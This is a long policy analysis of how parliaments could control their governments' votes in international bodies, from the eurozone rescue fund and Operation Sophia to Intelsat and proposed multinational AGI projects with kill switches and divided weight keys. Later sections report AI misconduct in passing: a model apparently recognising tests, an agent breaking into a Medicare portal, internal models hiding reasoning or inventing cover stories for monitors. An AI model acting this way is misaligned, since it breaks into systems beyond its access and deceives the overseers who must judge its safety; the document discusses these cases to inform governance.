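More than 11,700 people joined constitutional complaints against the treaty and related laws. The judges took about two months to decide whether to stop ratification, instead of the usual year or more, according to *Yes, but one more thing*, a commentary on the ruling. The Federal Constitutional Court's *2 BvR 1390/12* (2012), issued that September, let Germany ratify on two conditions. There had to be a firm limit on what Germany could be required to pay without its representative's agreement, and the secrecy rules could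 not prevent the Bundestag and Bundesrat from receiving comprehensive information.

The judges thought the treaty probably allowed this already. The secrecy rules seemed meant to keep information from outsiders such as traders, not from parliaments that had to approve the ESM's decisions. But the ESM or another member might read the text differently, so Germany had to secure this reading under international law and make clear that the treaty would not bind Germany at all if its reservation failed.

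The other governments agreed within 15 days. On 27 September 2012, representatives of all 17 members declared that the secrecy rules "do not prevent providing comprehensive information to the national parliaments". The Treaty Database's *Treaty establishing the European stability mechanism* lists the same text for every member and records that the declaration was an "essential basis" for their consent to the treaty.

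Schelling's tactic worked here under nearly ideal conditions. Everyone could see that a court had bound the German government, Germany was providing more than a quarter of the capital, and the other governments gave up little by accepting the demand. A letter from Finland's finance ministry, Valtiovarainministeriö's *Euroalueen jäsenvaltioiden yhteinen julistus Euroopan vakausmekanismin perustamista koskevan sopimuksen tulkinnasta* (2012), shows that the ministry also sent the Finnish parliament's Grand Committee a draft of the text a week before the governments agreed to it.

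The declaration removed an obstacle but gave no parliament a new right to information. It protects information that parliaments receive "as foreseen by national regulation", so a parliament with weak rights under national law gained little. The Bundestag gained more because the ESM Financing Act forbids German representatives to cite the fund's secrecy rules when Bundestag members ask for information.

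In June 2012 the Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the "ESM/Euro Plus Pact"* (2012) found that the German government had violated the Bundestag's right to information by withholding information about the ESM while the fund was still being planned.

### How long approval takes

Court records give dates for three German decisions.

| Decision | Request | Approval | Time |
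|---|---|---|---|
| First rescue of Greece | Greece applies for aid, 23 April 2010 | German law dated 7 May 2010 | 14 days |
| Second rescue of Greece | Greece asks for more loans, 8 February 2012 | Bundestag vote, 27 February 2012 | 19 days |
| German ships for an EU naval operation | Government asks the Bundestag, 16 September 2015 | Bundestag vote, 1 October 2015 | 15 days |

Parliament caused only part of this delay. In the Greek cases, the time is counted from Greece's request for help, so it includes the time the lenders took to work out the terms. These cases suggest that a parliament can approve a very large commitment in two or three weeks, at least when the government has a majority and wants a decision. They do not show how quickly the Bundestag could act if it had only two days.

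To save time at the start, the ESM Financing Act requires the government to send the Bundestag a first assessment within seven days of a country's request. The Bundestag must also take the eurozone's deadlines into account. Secondary-market purchases could move much faster than the Greek loans, since the temporary fund's guidelines gave the European Commission one or two days to prepare the conditions. But the judges' reason for letting the panel approve these purchases was secrecy rather than speed.

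### Operation Sophia: documents that arrived after the vote

In April 2015 EU leaders decided to act against people smugglers in the Mediterranean. Planning for the naval operation that followed, later named Sophia, began with a document called a crisis management concept. The German government had a draft by 30 April. Members of the Green parliamentary group asked for it several times, but the Foreign Office replied that it was only a draft and concerned "pure" EU defence policy.

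The Council approved the concept and the operation on 18 May. Three days later the Foreign Office let members of three Bundestag committees read the document in a secure room. It refused to provide the text under the law on cooperation in EU affairs, "so as not to set a precedent". Members of four more committees gained access later.

Seven years later, in October 2022, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the government's duty to inform the Bundestag about EU matters also covers foreign and defence policy (*Federal Government should have notified Parliament as early as possible*, 2022). The court said the government should have passed on the concept as soon as it arrived, while members could still influence the German position.

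The Federal Constitutional Court's full judgment in *EUNAVFOR MED* (2022) also limits the use of secure reading rooms. The government must inform all members of the Bundestag, not just selected committees. Providing a document in classified form does not normally satisfy this duty, because parliament is supposed to debate important decisions in public. The government may withhold information to protect state security or its own internal deliberations, but it must tell the Bundestag that it is doing so and explain why. Members can then challenge the reasons in court.

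The government had not claimed that the Sophia document needed to be confidential, so the judges did not decide whether it could have shared a classified version with all members. But they rejected the government's handling of a letter from the Turkish prime minister to Chancellor Angela Merkel. The government had argued only that the letter was personal correspondence, although newspapers reported that he had sent it to all 28 EU leaders.

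Verfassungsblog's *Mehr Parlament in der Außenpolitik und mehr Außenpolitik im Parlament* (2022) welcomed the judgment as requiring the government to reverse its practice. But the ruling came too late for Operation Sophia, which had already ended. Parties also have only six months to bring such a case, and the Left party's complaints about the concept failed because the party applied seven months after the government had opened the reading room.

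The Bundestag did vote on sending German ships, with 449 of 568 votes in favour, but only after the Council had settled the operation's purpose and plan. Members could still keep German ships out, but they had lost their chance to influence the plan before the government agreed to it.

### What a smaller panel gives up

Governments prefer small panels for secret business because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know the secret. If each person has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 9% with nine people, 34% with 41, and almost 100% with 620. If each person's chance is 0.1%, the figures fall to about 1%, 4% and 46%. Ministers and officials can leak too, so excluding members of parliament does not guarantee secrecy.

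The drawback is that very few people decide. The two members of parliament who challenged the German panel warned that it could act with only five of its nine members present, so three votes would be a majority. Even a panel that matches the balance of parties cannot reflect the disagreements within them, and a member of parliament who belongs to no party group has little chance of a seat.

In Denmark's European Affairs Committee, each spokesperson represents a whole party, even when the committee meets behind closed doors. A dozen people can therefore decide in private on behalf of all 179 members of parliament. But if the matter is secret, spokespeople may be unable to consult the colleagues whose seats they are committing.

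The Danish government can also ask for a mandate at short notice, but it may be partly responsible for the urgency. With the eight late requests of February 2008, for example, members needed the proposals earlier, and a smaller committee would not have solved that problem. Rules for urgent votes should therefore distinguish a sudden crisis from a negotiation that the government could have disclosed weeks before.

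Secrecy also makes it harder for voters to hold members responsible. While a proposed bond purchase is secret, members of the German panel cannot explain why they support it, warn the public against it, or ask an outside economist whether the minister's figures make sense. The panel must later report the content and result of its discussions, but the ESM Financing Act does not expressly require it to reveal how each member voted, so voters may not learn what their own party's representative did.

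### Is confidential approval only a ritual?

Sceptics can argue that a secret vote merely gives the government political cover. The governing parties have a majority on the panel, the minister provides most of the facts, and outsiders cannot tell whether members examined the proposal or just accepted it.

The German panel's record does not settle the question. The Court suspended the original panel before it could decide anything, and there is no public sign that its successor has ever approved or refused a bond purchase. Neither rescue fund is known to have bought bonds on the secondary market, so the successor has probably had nothing to decide.

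Public votes can also be largely a formality. In the summer of 2020, members of the Bundestag gained access to European Central Bank documents only four days before debating whether the bank's bond purchases were proportionate. They could read some of the documents only in a secure room, and the debate was due to last 30 minutes. By 2019, the Bundestag had also approved every military deployment the government had proposed.

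But members can have power even if they never refuse approval. In 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder nearly lost the vote on sending troops to Afghanistan, and won only by making it a question of confidence in his government. The revolt was possible because every member had a vote. If a panel of nine had decided instead, party leaders could have nominated loyal members, and the rebels might have had no say.

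Closed meetings can still be effective if they come early enough. Finland's Grand Committee meets in private, yet the Finnish parliament influenced its government's position on the ESM in 2011. The secure reading room for Operation Sophia fits the sceptics' description much better, because members saw the plan only after the Council had approved it.

Unlike the reading room, the German panel can stop a purchase. If it refuses, the minister must vote no and the ESM cannot go ahead. But the governing parties can approve a purchase on their own. The ESM treaty itself needed two-thirds majorities in both German chambers, which gave opposition parties the power to block it. The members who challenged the original panel wanted a similar protection, the right for opposition members to send a decision back to the full chamber, but the ESM Financing Act does not include it.

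## What would a multinational AGI project put to a vote?

The Bundestag could share out control over Germany's vote in the eurozone rescue fund because the fund's treaty listed the decisions its governors would take. No multinational AGI project exists, so there is no official list of the votes a parliament might want to control. The best substitute is a proposal that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026 with a draft treaty attached.

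### How close have governments come?

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, the nearest thing yet to an official step towards such a project. It will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years. The laboratory will work on frontier models, the most capable of their time, and should start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

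This is still a long way from a joint AGI project. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* describes the venture only as a collaboration to foster startups. The money is also modest compared with the $1 trillion that Forethought projects the largest single training run will cost by the end of the decade. The initiative looks more like a first step towards the partnership proposed in Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), in which "bridge powers" would build frontier models together to depend less on the two leading AI powers.

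Governments' other agreements in 2026 concerned oversight or research, and none would have governments build AGI together. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China promotes as a body for cooperation and governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) covers an October initiative to speed up science with advanced AI and give researchers more computing power.

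### Nine founders and their shares

Forethought's proposal is a work in progress, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

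Member countries would need the project's approval for any training run above a set size, and would have to show that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. A country that joined would give up much of its freedom to develop advanced AI on its own. In return, it would get a vote on the joint project, weighted by its share of ownership.

| Who holds the equity | Share | Do they vote? |
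|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear if they are not members |
| Other buyers, including companies | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained large models without permission and has not attacked a member. Half of the 10% is divided equally among these countries and half by population. The proposal gives voting rights to countries in general, but it also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so a country that accepts the rules without joining might own shares but have no vote.

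Even some founders could lack a seat on the governing board, which is limited to countries that provide more than 1% of the investment. The proposal does not specify how the eight smaller founders would divide their 15%. If they divided it by the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%.

### Which decisions need more than a simple majority

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. The draft treaty names nine "major" decisions that need two-thirds of the votes:

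- which company or companies will develop the AI
- limits on the "model spec", the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy
- whether to hand intellectual property to private companies
- whether to turn away a country or company that wants to join and accepts the terms
- whether a non-member is in good standing
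- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

Members would also need a two-thirds majority to adopt a "responsible scaling policy", a set of safety conditions for developing more powerful models.

The list covers some irreversible decisions, above all the release of weights. But it does not include starting a training run or using a finished model inside the project. The word "deploy" might cover internal use, but the draft does not define it, and AI companies often use it to mean making a model available to customers.

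How much this matters depends on the main risk. If it is that customers will misuse a model, a vote before release is early enough. But Forethought wants an international project partly so that its members can slow down during an "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves AI. Most of that work would happen inside the project, with models that no customer had used. By the time the members voted on deploying a model, the project might already have used it to build its successor.

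One reason to leave training runs off the list is that a vote on every run would be slow and poorly informed, since developers carry out many runs and nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before it exists. The scaling policy could instead require a two-thirds vote only for runs above a certain size, or before the project first lets a model do AI research with little supervision. If the policy didn't specify who decides whether its conditions have been met, that would be an ordinary decision, which the United States could make alone.

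The same goes for a pause in development, the project's budget, and changes to the size above which members' own training runs need approval. Forethought accepts this degree of American control because it doubts the United States would join otherwise, and because it wants quick decisions.

The draft gives legislatures no role in any of these votes. Many countries would need their parliament's approval to ratify such a treaty, but that requirement comes from their own constitutions. The draft's arrangements are also interim. Members would have to agree on permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Some parliaments might therefore get a second treaty to consider, but only after the most important votes.

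### When could the United States decide alone?

With 52% of the votes, the United States needs another 14.67 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The eight other founders have 15 between them, so their unanimous support would be just enough. The United States could also reach two-thirds without any of them if it had the support of countries that bought 14.67 of the 23 points on sale. The eight founders and every country in good standing could not block a decision by themselves, because they would have only 25 points together and would need more than 33.33.

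These figures assume that all equity carries votes. Companies' shares carry none, and the proposal does not specify whether they still count towards the total. If *n*% of the equity is excluded from the total, the American share of the votes is 52 ÷ (100 − *n*), which reaches two-thirds when *n* is 22.

| Equity left out of the count | Points that count | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs |
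|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 14.67 |
| 10 points owned by companies | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| 22 points owned by companies | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| All 23 points on sale, because nobody has bought them yet | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Those 23, plus the 10 for countries in good standing | 67 | 77.6% | None |

Companies might never buy 22 of the 23 points. The fourth row is more worrying, because the project could start in that situation. Unless unsold equity counts in the total, the United States would start with enough votes to make every major decision alone, and would lose that power only when other countries had bought more than one point. Some of the most important choices, such as which company builds the AI, would come early.

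Under the opposite rule, non-voting points would count in the total. If companies owned 22 such points, these would work like permanent votes against. The United States would still need 14.67 more points but could get them only from holders of the remaining 26. Opponents with just over 11.33 points could block a major decision, and the other founders could easily reach that number together. The treaty's rule for counting non-voting shares could therefore decide whether America's allies had a veto or no power.

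The proposal's summary contains a second test that would make this much less important. Major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade at least five other founders, and any four founders could block a decision, whatever their equity. The United States would still have a veto, because everyone else together has only 48% of the votes.

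The draft treaty omits this test and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This is probably an oversight, since the draft is meant to spell out the proposal in more detail. But if governments signed the text as it stands, a model could be deployed over the objections of eight of the nine founders. A two-thirds majority could also amend the treaty, and the draft does not specify whether an amendment would bind countries that voted against it or did not ratify it.

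### Shutdown switches and divided keys

Voting rules are of little use to the other founders if the United States can ignore them. Half of the project's computing power would be on American territory, and an American government that had just obtained AGI might seize the data centres. The proposal therefore gives the leadership of every founding country access to "kill switches" that can shut the data centres down.

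If one leader could use a switch without the others, each of the nine countries would have a veto over the project's continued operation, even those with less than 2% of the votes. This would strongly deter an American takeover, but it would also let a single government stop the project over an unrelated dispute or by mistake. The proposal does not specify whether leaders could act alone or what would entitle them to act.

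Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a way for countries to share the power to shut a project down. Each country gets a cryptographic key with which it regularly sends a signed message to the data centres, which keep running only as long as enough messages arrive. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for instance, any six could shut the project down by withholding their messages, but five could not. Bostrom suggests this to protect foreign investors in an American company, but it would suit a project run by governments just as well.

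As a further safeguard, Forethought proposes that the project, if technically feasible, encrypt the model weights and distribute parts of them among the founders, so that at least six of the nine would have to act together to decrypt them. This might give the founders a say over internal use that the list of major decisions does not, because the project cannot run a model without its weights. But if the founders unlocked a model for testing and it stayed unlocked, they would have no say over how it was used afterwards.

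The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the divided weights, so it lacks all three protections that the summary gives founders regardless of how much equity they own. National leaders would hold the switches, so a president or prime minister could use one, or decline to, without a vote in the project or at home.

### Intelsat, where a company cast the American vote

Forethought's model is Intelsat, the organisation that built and ran the first global communications satellite network (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Voting shares depended on expected use of the network, which gave the United States about 60%. Newcomers could receive at most 17% in total, taken proportionally from the founders, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

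Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 points, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. If 60 days passed without agreement on certain matters, including the budget and launches, 8.5 extra points were enough. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

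This rule avoids the counting problem in Forethought's AGI proposal. It required a fixed number of points on top of the American vote, so the United States could never satisfy it alone, however many shares dropped out of the total. In practice, Intelsat took most decisions unanimously, perhaps partly because members who expected to be outvoted had little to gain by voting no, as in the EU's Council.

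The American vote belonged to a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), which Congress had authorized in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. Telecommunications companies owned half of its shares and the general public owned the other half. Each group had six representatives on the 15-member board, and the president appointed the other three directors. COMSAT also managed the satellite network for Intelsat's first 15 years, so it could vote on how its own work was supervised.

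Three directors could not control a board of 15, so the government relied mainly on instructions. The 1962 Act required the president to supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments and international bodies and keep them consistent with American foreign policy. In later decades the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the industry, worked out COMSAT's instructions together. Congress created this arrangement by law but did not vote on the instructions.

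American influence shrank when permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the US share of the weighted vote at 40% and created an assembly in which every country had one vote. Governments sat in the assembly, while national telecommunications operators such as COMSAT usually held the weighted votes. A legislature that wanted to control its country's position now had to consider two representatives, one from the government and one usually from the operator.

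By the 1990s private satellite companies were complaining that Intelsat's status as a treaty organisation gave it unfair advantages. Congress had no vote in Intelsat, and COMSAT could not have privatised it alone, so Congress put pressure on Intelsat by threatening to limit its access to American customers. The ORBIT Act of March 2000 directed the Federal Communications Commission to restrict the services Intelsat could sell in the United States if it did not privatise in a way that protected competition. Basic telephone traffic and occasional television broadcasts were exempt. The Act set a deadline of April 2001, and Intelsat became a private company that July.

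The Act was only one cause of Intelsat's privatisation. Its members had already agreed to privatise in principle in 1999, and Forethought attributes the change mainly to competition from other satellites and fibre-optic cables and to the end of the Cold War, during which the United States had a political reason to support the organisation. Congress probably influenced the timing and terms more than the decision itself. Even so, it put pressure on the whole organisation without having to direct anyone's vote. An AGI project that sold its services would also need customers, and the threats Forethought lists that allies could use to bring the United States into a joint project include closing their markets to American AI.

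### A council of states or a company with shareholders

Other designs would give parliaments different votes to control, or hardly any. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a body under the United Nations that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme. All member states would vote in a General Assembly, which would approve the budget and ratify major policies. A smaller Executive Council would enforce the rules and respond to new risks. It would include leading AI nations, a rotating group of other members, and company representatives, and would decide by qualified majority, with no vetoes.

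Countries with advanced AI would each start with 100 votes in the Assembly, a middle group with 50 and the rest with 25. Companies and civil society groups would share another 200. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all votes. Suppose 190 countries joined, with five in the top group and 25 in the middle one. The other 160 would have 4,000 of the 5,950 starting votes, just enough to pass a critical decision without the support of any country with advanced AI. The top group would get extra votes for its technological contributions and the middle group for population, but Christoph does not say how many, so it is impossible to tell who would control the Assembly.

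Another rule would stop any member or coalition from using more than 40% of the votes. Taken literally, this would make critical decisions impossible, because the countries that form a two-thirds majority are a coalition. The rule could work only if the treaty distinguished permanent blocs from countries that happen to agree.

Christoph's plan goes further than Forethought's in controlling research before it starts, since a Scientific Advisory Board would have to approve AGI research proposals. But the board's members would be experts serving five-year terms, so a parliament could not influence these approvals by instructing its government. A country without a seat on the Executive Council would have no vote on how the organization responded to an emergency.

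Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, one or more ordinary companies, probably in the United States, would develop AGI, with no new international organisation. People, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in these companies. A country would have a vote only as a shareholder, through its government or a public fund. Shareholders seldom decide when a company releases a product. A government could also buy a large part of the company and still have little say in how it was run, because shares could carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others carry ten, and those allocated to founders and other key parties carry 1,000.

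The country where the company is based has far more power, which does not depend on a vote. Its government can prohibit a product or stop development until the company meets safety standards. Other governments can regulate what the company sells on their territory, and might seize data centres there as a last resort. The United States Congress can pass a law that binds the company directly, which is simpler than controlling a representative abroad. Parliaments elsewhere could protect their own markets but could not stop the company from training or using a model in the United States.

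| Design | Where a country votes | Important decisions without a national vote |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's AGI project | On a governing board, in proportion to equity | Use of the shutdown switches |
| Christoph's UN body | In the Assembly, and in the Council if it has a seat | Approval of research proposals |
| Bostrom's company model | At shareholders' meetings, if it owns voting shares | Most decisions on training and release, subject to the host country's laws |

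Bostrom argues that his model could rely on existing property rights and company law, whereas governments would need years to negotiate a treaty organisation. He concedes that some countries might see a collaboration between governments as more legitimate than a foreign company. He also doubts that legislation can keep up if AI advances very quickly, and suggests that the company meet regularly with a government task force, perhaps joined by the president and the leaders of Congress when the stakes are high. Legislators would then hear about decisions early, but the meetings would give them no vote, and legislators from other countries would not attend.

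## Which of these devices would work in an AGI project?

Parliaments can most easily control votes that are rare, announced well in advance and held on a finished text. Decisions in a multinational AGI project would vary widely on these points. Governments might amend the founding treaty once in a decade, but they might have only minutes to stop a model that had begun breaking into other computer systems.

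The table rates how well six devices would work for five kinds of decision. It assumes a project like the one Forethought proposes, in which major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The ratings are this reference's own assessment, based on how the devices have worked elsewhere.

| Device | Treaty change | Budget | Rules for the model's behaviour | Deployment or release | Emergency shutdown |
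|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Good: rare, with a finished text | Good for new contributions; too slow for routine spending | Good for basic limits; too slow for small revisions | Good for releasing weights; workable for deployment with about three weeks' notice | Harmful: the model keeps running while members debate |
| Mandate | Fair: shapes the text, but parliament still needs a vote on the result | Good: the minister can bargain over amounts | Good: a committee can follow successive drafts | Fair: fast, but relies on a few spokespeople | Poor: no time for a meeting |
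| Directed vote | Fair: can rule out a named change | Fair: can cap the contribution | Good for fixed prohibitions | Fair: needs a trigger that outsiders can check | Fair: can order support for a halt after a defined event |
| Condition of consent | Good: can require the legislature's consent to every amendment | Fair: can limit liability from the start | Fair: can demand certain limits before the country joins | Fair: must describe models that nobody has built yet | Good: can let the government act first and report later |
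| Scrutiny reserve | Poor: too weak for a lasting commitment | Fair: gives members time to examine the figures | Fair: gives members time to comment | Poor: other countries can vote without waiting | Harmful: delays a halt |
| Control of money | Poor: many amendments cost nothing | Good: the project cannot spend what it does not receive | Fair: works only when the project needs new funds | Poor: members have already paid for the model | Poor: takes months |

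For treaty changes, a parliament could combine two devices. A condition of consent would require the government to attend every amendment conference and vote yes or no, as the US Senate required for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Prior approval would require the government to get parliament's consent before voting yes. The country could still lose the vote, so the condition should also specify whether the country must then leave.

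Parliaments' control of money could give them influence each time the project needed funds. Forethought proposes that the project sell part of its equity in stages to finance successive training runs, with founders investing in proportion to their equity. If a run cost $1 trillion, the eight smaller founders would owe almost $19 billion each on average, and few finance ministers could promise that much without parliament's approval. This influence would fade if the project began to fund its training runs from customer revenue.

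Parliaments could judge the rules for a model's behaviour more easily than most technical subjects, because members do not need to know how a model works to have a view on whom it should obey. For example, Forethought suggests in its draft treaty that the rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. A statute could require a representative to vote against any set of rules without that provision, which would leave the government little to interpret.

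Prior approval is worth a delay of several weeks when the project plans to release a model's weights, because it cannot take back weights that people have already copied. Prior approval is harder to justify for each small extension of a service, because the project can withdraw a model that runs in its own data centres, though perhaps only after customers have misused it.

Requiring prior approval for an emergency shutdown would be a mistake. Parliaments usually want to stop ministers from committing the country to something before members have agreed. Here the danger comes from letting the model run, so it continues while the minister waits for parliament.

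### Ten days to a vote

An invented case shows how the devices might interact. The project's managers want to offer a new model to outside customers, and the board will vote in ten days. The German law that approved the treaty requires Germany's representative to vote against any deployment unless the Bundestag has consented to it. The Dutch government has promised its parliament a scrutiny reserve. An American statute requires the US representative to oppose any model that has not passed independent tests of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

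- **Monday, day 1.** The managers send governments a classified safety case of 400 pages, which sets out the evidence that the model is safe to deploy. Berlin forwards it to the Bundestag that evening. The Dutch minister tells the board that the Netherlands cannot agree yet.
- **Tuesday, day 2.** German members read the document in a secure room. Most of their advisers have no security clearance and cannot help.
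- **Wednesday, day 3.** A Dutch committee sends its minister 50 questions. One asks whether the project is already using the model itself.
- **Thursday, day 4.** At a closed hearing in Berlin, the project's chief scientist says the model passed its safety tests. An outside researcher replies that it seems to recognise when people are testing it, so its good behaviour proves little.
- **Friday, day 5.** The Dutch minister answers that the model has been helping to build its successor for six weeks.
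- **The weekend, days 6 and 7.** Testers find a way around the model's safeguards. The developers retrain it and send out a new version on Sunday night.
- **Monday, day 8.** The independent testers report that the new version passed nine of ten biological tests and that the tenth was inconclusive. The US commerce secretary, whom the statute puts in charge of applying it, decides that the model has passed. Several senators disagree.
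- **Tuesday, day 9.** The German governing parties cannot agree whether Thursday's hearing covers the new version, and postpone the Bundestag's vote for a week. The Dutch committee also asks for more time.
- **Wednesday, day 10.** Germany votes no, as its law requires, and the Netherlands abstains. The United States and the six other founders vote yes. Several countries that have bought equity join them, which brings the total to just over two-thirds, and the project deploys the model.

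The Bundestag had full control of the German vote but could not stop the deployment. Ten days was also too short, since the German approvals of loans to Greece and of a naval mission took 14 to 19 days. The Dutch reserve had no effect on the result, but it let a committee ask the most useful question of the ten days.

Only the American statute could have blocked the proposal by itself, since no proposal can reach two-thirds without the United States. The statute failed because the executive decided what "passed" meant. Congress could have tied the vote to a date instead, as it did in 1989 for environmental assessments at the World Bank. If the law had required a no vote unless the test results had been available for 30 days, the managers would have known to submit them earlier.

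If two more founders had copied the German rule and their parliaments had also run out of time, only five founders would have voted yes, and the proposal would have failed even though no parliament had found the model unsafe. The managers could then have blamed parliamentary procedure for the delay, with some justification.

### Choices that never reach the board

In the invented case, managers put the model to work on its successor without asking any government. Companies already make such decisions. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some think the companies should stop training new models.

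An AI model can do damage outside the organization that developed it even if it is only used internally. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious incidents to unreleased models. One was an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

A multinational project could run into the same problem. Under Forethought's proposal, the project would contract development out to one or more companies, and the contract might let the companies' managers decide how models are used internally. If the project never sold or released its best models, parliaments could fully control their governments' votes on deployment and still have no say over the most powerful systems.

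The board can vote on these choices if the treaty requires managers to submit them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) develops this idea for a project run by the US government alone. The project's developers would have to present a safety case before training starts, after the first main phase of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems, data or computing power. A board would have to approve each step by a supermajority. Congress would give the board this authority by statute, so the project's leaders could not simply overrule it.

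This would create more votes than most parliaments could handle. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. If a project increased its effective compute a thousandfold, it would go through about ten, five or four rounds of testing under these respective thresholds. If the board voted at each of the four steps in every round, it would hold roughly 40, 20 or 16 votes.

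A parliament could not give three weeks to each of 40 technical votes, and would probably start approving them without reading much. It could instead require its consent to the list of steps and to any weakening of that list, and leave most individual votes to its government. It might still require its approval before the first internal use of a model much more capable than its predecessors.

### Learning of a problem in time

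A parliament usually depends on its government for information, but the government may not have it either. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs how news of one incident reached Canberra. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending inside the company, without the safeguards that public models usually have. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

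OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the agency that runs Medicare, using an address for public tips. The agency's staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Parliament received the correspondence on 23 November, after a senator asked for it.

OpenAI was therefore responsible for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office learned of the breach. A stronger duty on ministers to inform parliament would have changed little during that time. The government now plans to penalise companies that do not report such incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government has not published the full review it commissioned, apparently for national security reasons.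 The direct effects of this breach were minor, but a project that relied on the same chain of emails could be just as slow to report a serious one.

The people in charge may also misunderstand their own model. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story to satisfy the people monitoring them. If that happened in the project, the minister could pass on everything the developers knew and still mislead parliament.

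Parliaments would struggle to find people qualified to do the checking. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the US government's existing auditors have the technical knowledge for it, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments build technical capacity in the legislature as well as the executive. Even a small permanent staff with security clearance would have helped the German members on day 2.

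Lay members have an easier task if the developers have to prove that a model is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and that a project should pause when it cannot make one. Members who cannot judge a model can still ask whether independent testers accept the developers' argument. If the testers disagree with each other, a legislature can treat that as enough reason to refuse.

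The work could also move faster than any committee. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. An internal system found the proof, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of agent time.

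Two efforts of that length would fit into the first eight days of the invented case. AI research may not speed up as much as mathematics, because a computer can check a proof almost immediately, whereas training a new model takes time and many chips. But a project with thousands of capable agents could change its methods several times while a parliament studied one safety case. Members would do better to set limits in advance and require the project to halt when it reaches them than to try to follow each step.

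### Whose legislature matters

Forethought would invite China to join as a non-founding member, but a legislature that never defies its government cannot control that government's vote, whatever the law says. Such a government could get parliamentary consent overnight when it wanted a decision, and cite a slow parliamentary process when it wanted a delay. The other members would struggle to prove that the process was a sham, although Schelling's theory suggests that they would not believe the government if it claimed to be constrained by its parliament.

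A treaty cannot give a country an independent legislature, but it can avoid giving governments extra votes or time merely because they claim to need parliamentary consent. It can also make some safeguards, such as inspections and a fixed waiting period for everyone, independent of national politics. Democracies also differ in how independent their legislatures are. A government with a disciplined majority will usually get the consent it wants, as the Bundestag's record on military deployments suggests.

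The US Congress would matter more than all the other legislatures, because the United States would have the most votes and Congress could pass laws binding data centres on American territory. Such a law could go much further than a voting instruction. For example, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until new rules were in place, and then require federal approval for deployment, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

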